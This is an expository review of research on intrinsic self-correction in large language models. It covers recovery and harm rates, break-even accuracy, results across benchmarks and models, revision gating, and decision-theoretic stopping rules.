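# Why language models fail to self-correct: cost perception, stopping criteria and confabulation as candidate causes

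## What self-correction is and how its success is measured

Self-correction is the practice of having a large language model check its own answer and revise it. A person or program asks the model a question, then instructs it to review its answer and give a final version. Sometimes the revision fixes a mistake, and sometimes it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In a number of experiments, revising left the model less accurate than before. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model doesn't give the correct answer at the first attempt if it is able to correct itself.

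### What a second pass adds

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make the choice more random. This process never erases earlier text. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that once a wrong number is in the text, later tokens depend on it, and the model can correct the error only by writing more tokens.

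A second pass runs the same loop on a longer input. The model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed, are the same as before. The input now holds the original question, the first answer and an instruction; one that Huang and colleagues used begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, write the step as

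ŷ₂ ~ p(y | x, ŷ₁)

where x is the question, ŷ₁ the first answer and ŷ₂ the revised one, drawn from the model's probabilities given both. Their argument is that ŷ₁ came out of the same model and the same question, so conditioning on it cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. Huang and colleagues reason in a similar way that the review instruction is just an additional prompt, which may pull the model away from its best response to the original one.

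This argument has a gap, because a second pass adds computation even though it adds no new evidence, and computation can work out what the question already implied. Someone who has guessed the solution to an equation can check it without outside help by substituting it back. Whether language models benefit from such checks is an empirical question, and Tao and colleagues present their claim as a prediction to test.

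### With and without outside help

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "self-correction" for any procedure in which a model refines its responses while in use, with or without tools and outside knowledge. This definition includes intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer without new evidence, tool results or an outside verdict. It also includes revision with external feedback on the answer, such as a failed software test, a retrieved document or a person's objection.

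Some early studies, with little comment, ended the revision loop as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. A key used this way is called an oracle, and it isn't available in real use. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with and without an oracle on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level math word problems. With the oracle, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two.

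Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the information it has. If the first prompt is careless and the review prompt contains better instructions, the improvement may come from those instructions rather than from self-correction.

In the experiments described so far, the model was asked to check its answer in a new turn of the conversation, after finishing it. A model can also correct itself midway through its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards a final answer. Reasoning models, which developers train (usually by reinforcement learning) to write long traces before answering, do much of their checking there. Silver and colleagues studied this by letting a model begin a solution, having another model plant an error in it, and then letting the first model continue as though the text were all its own. In one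 problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 and arrived at $15. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12, without being asked to check anything.

Evidence from one setting can't replace evidence from the other. Inside a trace, the model hasn't yet given a final answer. In a new turn it has, and the request to review that answer may itself suggest that something is wrong. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that planted errors may be easier for a model to spot than its own.

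### Five steps and three candidate causes

Researchers have found it useful to take revision apart. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, separate finding a mistake from correcting it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) and Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, both distinguish detecting that an error exists from locating it. A system that revises answers also has to settle which version to submit and when to finish, which makes five steps:

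1. Detect that the answer contains an error.
2. Locate the error.
3. Produce a better answer.
4. Decide whether the new answer replaces the old one.
5. Stop.

A model can reach a right answer without going through all five steps. When Li asked Claude 3 Haiku whether its wrong solutions to 148 mathematics problems were correct, it flagged only 10% as wrong. When told to verify and correct the same solutions, it reached the right answer on 29%. It probably got some of these right by solving the problem again, without detecting an error. A successful revision is therefore weak evidence that the model knew what was wrong, and a revision can fail at any of the five steps.

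Why revision fails is in dispute, and this report examines three candidate causes. The first is cost perception, meaning that the model does not account for the computation more thinking takes, or the consequences of a mistake, when it keeps or changes an answer. The second is the stopping criterion, meaning that the model lacks a good rule for when to end, so it may stop before it reaches an error or continue past a right answer. The third is confabulation, meaning that the model produces plausible justifications that do not reflect what caused its answer, and then fails to detect the error when it rereads them because they seem plausible. Two simpler explanations compete with all three: the model may fail to detect its errors, or may gain no new information by rereading them.

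### Four outcomes and two rates

Measuring self-correction starts with counting the transitions from first answers to revised answers. Each answer is right or wrong, so there are four possible transitions. The counts in the last column come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 models. They describe one round of intrinsic self-correction by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K.

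| First answer | Revised answer | Name | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserved answer | 186 |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | Recovery | 381 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Persistent error | 708 |

The recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The harm rate h is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls r the "critique score" and 1 − h the "confidence level". *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls r the correction rate, c, and h the corruption rate, γ.

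Now let A be the initial accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right at first. Revision loses a fraction h of that share and gains a fraction r of the remainder, 1 − A. The new accuracy is therefore A − Ah + (1 − A)r, and the change is

Δ = (1 − A)r − Ah

Setting Δ to zero and solving for A gives the break-even accuracy:

A* = r / (r + h)

A round of revision raises accuracy when A is below A* and lowers it when A is above A*. Equivalently, revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than A/(1 − A). A model that is right half the time needs a recovery rate higher than its harm rate, and a model that is right nine times in ten needs one more than nine times its harm rate. This condition applies to a single round; how repeated rounds affect accuracy is a separate question about when to stop. The formula also shows why the oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiment was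 so helpful. The oracle ended revision whenever the answer was right, which held h at zero, so Δ could never be negative.

### A worked example

Llama-3.1-8B began with 230 right answers out of 1,319, so A is 17.4%. It kept 186 of those and changed 44 to wrong ones, so h is 19.1%. It corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers, so r is 35.0%. The formula gives a gain of 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, or about 25.5 percentage points. Counting directly gives the same result, since 381 − 44 = 337 more right answers out of 1,319. Zhang puts the 95% interval for the gain at 22.9 to 28.4 points. The interval for the harm rate, 14.2% to 24.3%, is wider relative to its size because it is based on only 230 answers.

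Suppose a model with these same two rates started at 90% accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, it would overturn about 172 of its 900 right answers and repair about 35 of its 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy would drop by about 14 points. Even if it repaired all 100 wrong answers, its accuracy would still fall, because it would overturn more right answers than that. With these rates, self-correction leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy is near 65%.

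Tyen and colleagues make a similar calculation with rates they measured on a task about tracking shuffled objects, where an oracle identified the wrong step for the model. At those rates, accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%.

Holding the rates fixed is only an illustration. A model that starts at 90% is either a different model or is answering easier questions, and its remaining errors may be harder to fix. Li found that DeepSeek-Chat, at 94% accuracy, repaired 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 at 66%. (The DeepSeek figure is based on 30 errors, with an interval from 6% to 35%, so the difference could be due to chance.) Harm rates vary too. In Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Llama3-8B changed 8.3%. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama3-8B rose from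 71.0% to 78.1%, because GPT-4 Turbo started above its break-even point of about 88% and Llama3-8B started well below its own of about 84%. Their recovery rates were 23.9% and 44.9%.

Those figures also make the worked example's initial accuracy of 17.4% look strangely low, since the slightly older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same test. The gap between the two studies is even larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which initially scored 21.7% in Zhang's and 91.9% in Yang and colleagues'. Differences in prompts and scoring rules must account for much of this. In Zhang's paired records, an answer counts as wrong if the scoring program cannot find a number in it, so some of the 381 recoveries may be corrections of format rather than arithmetic. The example's own arithmetic is correct, but it is poor evidence of how much a well-prompted model gains from checking its work.

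### What the net change conceals

The net change in accuracy is the share of questions where revision corrects a wrong answer minus the share where it spoils a right one, so a small net change can hide many changes in both directions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%, with the model correcting its answers to 12.75% of all questions and spoiling its answers to 13.25%. It spoiled 38% of its initially right answers and corrected 20% of its wrong ones. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, but there no answers were corrected or spoiled. The procedure kept the old answer unless the model explicitly ordered a change, and no order to change took effect.

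We would also expect two large and nearly equal flows if the second pass corrected nothing. Suppose the model ignored its first answer and drew a new one from the same probabilities. On a question it gets right with probability p, the chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p)p, and the chance of going from right to wrong is p(1 − p). The flows therefore cancel on average, however many wrong answers become right. Tao and colleagues found roughly this pattern on a four-option mathematics test, where they could not statistically distinguish revision from redrawing for four of five models.

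Measuring harmful flips and recoveries separately is still useful because it shows what better selection of revisions could achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy would have been 47.75% if its harmful flips had been blocked and its recoveries kept. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a training method that raised the rate at which a model fixed its wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from 9.5% to 14.5%, and cut its rate of harmful flips from 15.8% to 1.4%.

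## When models revise successfully and when they do not

### The early claims

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which one language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it in light of the criticism, repeating the cycle if needed. Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *Designing AI Agents That Can Self Correct* reports an average improvement of 20% over seven tasks. Two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, improved results on reasoning tests with fixed right answers, according to their developers. RCI gained about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

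Later that year, Huang and colleagues pointed out that RCI and Reflexion had both used an oracle to decide when to stop revising. They tested the same kind of revision with and without the answer key on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. It omits GPT-3.5's GSM8K results, which appear above. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

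| Model | Test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
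| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, every model finished two rounds below its starting accuracy on every test. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell so far in the first round that it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Its oracle gain on the same test is also less impressive than it looks, because each question has only five options. A model that knew its first answer was wrong could repair half of its errors by guessing twice among the other four options, and GPT-3.5 repaired 57%.

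Some of the smaller losses involve few answers, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, or 100 on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183 in the first round. *Correction and Corruption* calculates from these totals that GPT-4 corrected between none and all of its nine wrong answers and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. In the oracle run, it could not spoil any right answers, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

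Studies that test revision only on wrong answers have a similar limitation. Li got Claude 3 Haiku to correct 60.8% of its errors through repeated reflection. But identifying those errors required an answer key, and the figure doesn't account for any correct answers that the same process would have made wrong.

Huang and colleagues traced a different problem in Self-Refine to its first prompt. One of its seven tasks, CommonGen-Hard, asks for a text that includes a given list of concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, and Huang and colleagues got a rise from 53.0 to 61.1 with the same prompts. When they moved the more informative instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. This change removed the gain on CommonGen-Hard, but it doesn't explain the results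 on the other six tasks.

Even when revision raises accuracy, the same computation may raise it more if used another way. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per question, accuracy reached 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, a method known as self-consistency, reached 88.2%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark of correction methods with and without outside feedback, tested on models including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The methods raised accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but simply asking for step-by-step reasoning gave competitive accuracy with less computation.

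### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. They concluded that self-correction does work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning (further training), or on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers break down into parts that the model can check separately.

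The conditions on feedback and training still look sound, and the reinforcement-learning result described earlier fits the condition on training. But feedback does not make every task repairable. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired programs in response to feedback, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

The best evidence for the condition on favourable tasks comes from the June 2026 study by Stav and colleagues. They chose tasks where a second look might plausibly help and ran five models on them at temperature zero. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one only means going through the clauses. They also used BBEH, with its open-answer and multiple-choice questions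 treated separately, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The model wrote a critique before revising on BBEH and HLE, but revised directly on SAT.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
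| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

All the gains on SAT and on open-answer BBEH are statistically significant. On the two multiple-choice sets, only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are significant. On SAT, Mistral Large changed a wrong answer to a right one on 32.5% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 2.1%. No other model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 0.4%. These results are hard to explain as the luck of a second attempt, because models that simply answered again would have made both kinds of change about equally often.

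The HLE gains are weaker evidence. Four of the five models started with accuracy between 9.5% and 16.5%, about what guessing among six to ten options would give, and they kept few of their right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 overturned 77% of its right answers, yet its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with.

The open-answer BBEH results weaken the survey's negative finding. All five models improved on a broad set of reasoning problems using only their own critiques. However, Stav and colleagues chose BBEH partly because many of its answers can be checked, so it is not a sample of tasks in general. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each BBEH sub-task for how checkable its answers are and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains were larger on the more checkable sub-tasks (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those needing more reasoning (0.54). On sub-tasks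 that rated low on both, such as recommending a film, revision tended to leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. They did not test whether self-consistency would have done better with the same amount of compute.

Results were less even in three word games, where 5 of 15 comparisons showed a significant gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

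Revision can fail to help even when answers are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) includes a rerun of Self-Refine on Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression using four given numbers to make 24. Checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.1 points to 29.6%, as it corrected wrong answers on 10.2% of the puzzles but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 14.3%. The reasoning model o3-mini rose by 3.1 points to 89.8%. Each net change is only three or four puzzles and could be chance, but GPT-4o shows nothing like the gains on SAT. On a word-sorting task, however, GPT-4o gained 10 points and o3-mini lost 1.25.

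### Open answers and multiple choice

The form of the answer may matter as well as the subject. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. One set asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. Six models revised their answers for up to five rounds: SmolLM2 1.7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

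When the models wrote free answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell, as they more often changed right answers to wrong ones. When they chose from options, they rarely changed their answers, right or wrong, so accuracy rose slowly. Accuracy was higher with options on the pronoun questions and higher with free answers on TruthfulQA, so neither format was better overall. These results are averages over six mostly small models and may hide large differences between them.

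Other results contradict the idea that multiple choice keeps answers stable. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA and Claude Haiku 4.5's large and nearly equal flows on BBEH both occurred on multiple-choice questions. The finding that open-answer questions leave more room for improvement has better support. On BBEH, four of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested gained more on open-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones, although the two sets contain different problems.

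### Twenty-nine models on three tests

The broadest comparison, which Zhang published in September 2026, covers 29 open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters but no commercial frontier models. The model families include Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and DeepSeek. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes-or-no questions about passages) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlations). Some combinations of model and test are missing, which leaves 82.

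One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Across the three benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 45 of the 82 cases.

The break-even rule explains how two models with similar starting accuracy moved in opposite directions on BoolQ. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its errors, while OLMo 3.1 32B corrected only 20.7%. But Llama also changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which put its break-even point at about 87%. It started just above that, at 89%, and lost 1.1 points. OLMo changed only 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its break-even point was about 94%. It started below that, at 86%, and gained 1.7 points.

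Several of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2, a coding model, dropped from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so either the model reversed most of its answers or the scoring program often failed to find an answer. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, the largest gain in the study. But three other models began at exactly 84.77% on that test, which suggests that they answered no to every question and that no is the correct answer to about 85% of them. If so, Qwen3-Coder-30B finished slightly below what it would have scored by always answering no, and much of its gain may have come from answering no more often.

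The strangely low starting accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, noted earlier, was common on GSM8K, where 18 of the 28 models started below 50%. In the one ordinary run that Zhang could audit in detail, the model had only 256 tokens for its answer, which may be too few for a worked solution. Token limits could also account for some of the gains by reasoning models. All five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points. Zhang audited a different reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and found that 650 of its 1,319 first traces reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. If the DeepSeek models ran under similar limits, the second pass gave them room to finish work the limit had cut off.

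Zhang acknowledges that paired records survive for only two of the GSM8K settings, and that the remaining figures come from summaries Zhang could not trace to individual answers. Zhang also notes that some summaries disagree. The main table shows Llama 3.1 70B rising from 35.5% to 36.1% on GSM8K, but a separate set of plots shows it falling from about 35.5% to 8.3%. The count of models that gained and lost is therefore better evidence that results vary than any single entry is of how a particular model behaves.

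### Choosing which answers to revise

If a system could tell in advance which answers revision would help, it could keep the recoveries and avoid the harmful flips. Zhang tried this with a gate, a small statistical classifier that decides for each question whether to revise the first answer. The classifier uses the model's confidence in that answer, the answer's length, and whether it follows the required format. Zhang trained it on labelled examples of helpful and harmful revisions.

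For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, the gate blocked useful revisions. It left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, without any of the 27.6-point gain that revision would have brought, and a DeepSeek-R1 model at 71.3%, when revising everything would have reached 77.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, almost all of the gain came from revision itself, and the gate added 0.6 points.

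Zhang also used a selector to decide, for each model and test, whether to keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the gate. It chose the gate for 24 of 28 models on BoolQ, 11 of 28 on GSM8K and 15 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer. The median saving in revision tokens was 56.5% on BoolQ but only 2% on Corr2Cause.

It is unclear what the gate had learned. On GSM8K and Corr2Cause, rules that used only format beat the first answers by a median of 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively, while rules that used only confidence gained 0.1 and 0 points. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of rule cover different sets of runs, but it suggests that some of the benefit came from catching malformed answers. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because it is impossible to confirm from the surviving files that every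 gate was tuned and tested on separate questions.

A simpler way to decide when to revise is to use the model's own judgement of its answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a test in which models revised whenever they judged their current answer wrong. Over repeated rounds, the models made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, because they often failed to recognise when an answer was right.

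Newer models have trouble with a similar choice. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tests GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then picked one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. The models did not rewrite their solutions, so this result bears on only one step of self-correction, choosing which answer to submit.

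### Harm rates near zero

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested repeated revision with seven models on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Their rule for when to revise again is the break-even condition given earlier, applied to each round. Their main empirical claim, which is stronger, is that a harm rate of about 0.5% separated the models that revision did not hurt from those it did. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The abstract's numbers don't quite add up, since it lists three models that did not lose accuracy and five that did, out of seven.

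A fixed boundary at 0.5% is unlikely to hold in general. By the break-even rule, a model that is right 90% of the time and repairs 20% of its errors gains from revision as long as its harm rate is below 2.2%. At 97% accuracy and the same recovery rate, the limit is 0.6%. The boundary may therefore reflect how accurate these models already were on these tests. OLMo 3.1 32B gained on BoolQ with a harm rate of 1.4%, and Mistral Large gained 30 points on SAT while changing about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

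Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's harm rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (A 2% harm rate can cause a loss of at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.) This is good evidence that harmful flips caused the loss, because changing the prompt removed both. But the verify-first prompt barely improved on the first answers, and it made little difference on models whose harm rates were already below the boundary.

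Evidence on models released in 2026 is still thin. Claude Opus 4.6 barely gained in Liu and Meng's tests, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained substantially in tests by Stav and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so it is unclear whether the models account for the difference.

### Task type, starting accuracy and wording

One proposed remedy for harmful revision is to set the temperature to zero and word the review prompt neutrally. Zero temperature is a sensible precaution because it rules out changes due to random sampling, but the answer can still change because the second pass has a different input. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and both lost accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made many harmful flips on the multiple-choice BBEH questions at temperature zero.

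Zhang had 11 models review the same first answers on BoolQ under five instructions. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. As the encouragement to switch grew stronger, changes from right to wrong answers increased relative to changes from wrong to right. The "neutral" instruction was itself cautious, because it told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Zhang gives no error margins for these averages, so small differences between the instructions may not be real.

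The best wording can also depend on the test. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on Llama 2. The prompt that asked the model to verify its answer and explain lowered accuracy the least on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 58.0% in the first round, but the most on CommonSenseQA, from 64.0% to 24.0%. Across these studies, careful wording has mostly reduced losses, and the large gains have come from particular combinations of model and task.

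Starting accuracy is a poor predictor of whether revision will help. In Zhang's GSM8K results, nine of the ten models that started above 50% improved. Of the 18 that started below 50%, seven improved, nine got worse and two stayed the same. We would expect the reverse from starting accuracy alone. Recovery and harm rates differed too much between models for starting accuracy to determine the outcome. The doubts about scoring and token limits apply here too. The clearest effect of a high starting accuracy is to leave little room for improvement. Gemini Pro improved on all four tasks in the table above, but by at most three points.

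Task type better predicts whether revision helps, at least at the extremes. On SAT, where a model can test an answer against explicit conditions, all five models improved and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, where a model can only check an answer by rereading the passage and judging again, most models got slightly worse. Between those extremes, results depend on the model. On Game of 24, for example, o3-mini improved and GPT-4o got worse, although both could have checked their answers with the same line of arithmetic.

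## How each candidate cause would produce the failure

The break-even rule explains why a round of revision raised or lowered accuracy over a whole test, but only after the test is scored. The model has to decide whether to revise each answer without knowing whether it is correct. Each of the three candidate causes would make the model get this decision wrong in a different way.

### When another pass is worthwhile

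Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, and let r and h be the recovery and harm rates, as before. Another pass repairs the answer with probability (1 − p)r and spoils it with probability ph. Let λ be how bad a harmful flip is relative to how good a recovery is, c the amount of computation the pass uses, and η the price of a unit of computation. Another pass is worthwhile when

(1 − p)r − λph > ηc

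With λ = 1 and free computation, this is the break-even condition again, applied to one answer instead of a whole test.

The inequality follows from Zhang's formula for the benefit of a revision policy. The benefit is the probability that the policy turns a wrong answer into a right one, minus λ times the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one, minus η times the expected cost of revising. For a single answer that the policy revises, these are the three terms above. Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0, so they weight both kinds of flip equally and ignore the cost of revising.

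The same comparison appears in older work on how a program should decide whether to keep thinking before it acts. In publications including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the program's decision minus the cost of the time the computation takes. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of their 1991 book, gives the improvement as the utility of the action chosen after the computation minus the utility of the action the program would otherwise have taken. In self-correction, those actions are submitting the revised answer and submitting the first one. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected improvement is (1 − p)r − ph.

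The resulting rule, stated in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), is to keep performing the computation with the highest net value until none has positive value, and then to act. A program that approximated this rule won six of eight games of Othello against a conventional search six moves deep, while examining about a sixtieth as many positions.

In this older version λ has to equal 1, because only the final answer counts. A higher λ makes sense if changing a right answer to a wrong one is worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected, perhaps because someone has already relied on the right answer. The importance of the question doesn't affect λ. If a right answer is worth 10 instead of 1, recoveries and harmful flips both count ten times as much, and computation matters less by comparison.

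### A worked example

Suppose r = 0.35, h = 0.04 and λ = 1, and computation carries no penalty. These rates are close to the ones Zhang measured for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ. The table compares the model's estimate of the value of another pass with the actual value.

| True p | p the model assumes | λ the model assumes | Value as judged | Decision | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.155 | Revise | +0.155 |
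| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.001 | Nearly indifferent | −0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.021 | Stop | +0.155 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.018 | Revise | −0.021 |

When p is 0.5, the pass has a 17.5% chance of repairing the answer and a 2% chance of spoiling it. When p is 0.9, the two chances are nearly equal. In the third row, the model overestimates its chance of being right and stops when it should revise. In the fourth, it ignores harmful flips, so revision always looks worthwhile. At these rates, stopping wrongly is a much worse mistake than revising wrongly, although a higher harm rate could reverse that.

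Raising λ to 5 lowers the break-even value of p from about 90% to 64%. A model that took this into account would leave alone an answer with a 75% chance of being right, even though it should revise the same answer at λ = 1.

A penalty on computation limits the number of passes a model should make. If the rates stay fixed and p starts at 0.5, the first four passes raise p by 0.155, 0.095, 0.058 and 0.035. With a penalty of 0.05 per pass, the model should make three passes and stop with about an 81% chance of being right. Without the penalty, it should continue, and its chance of being right would approach 90%.

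### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality is a simplification, because it assumes that the model makes one more pass and then submits. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value of a computation to also include the benefit of whatever the program does next. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that a program using this assumption tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. They also prove that such a program never continues when the ideal program would stop.

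Hay and colleagues show that the ideal program's average number of computations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, perfect information could add at most 0.1, so with a penalty of 0.02 per pass, the program averages at most five passes. Individual runs can still be far longer on some problems, so one very long reasoning trace does not prove that the stopping rule is poor.

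This ideal program keeps whichever option looks best after each computation, so more thinking never makes its decision worse on average, leaving aside the time and computing power used. A language model, however, can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so another pass can do harm even when time and computing power are unlimited.

The rates may also change as reasoning gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) held reasoning traces to set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. If every question had the same fixed rates, a model that started below its break-even point would gain less and less from continuing but would not start to lose.

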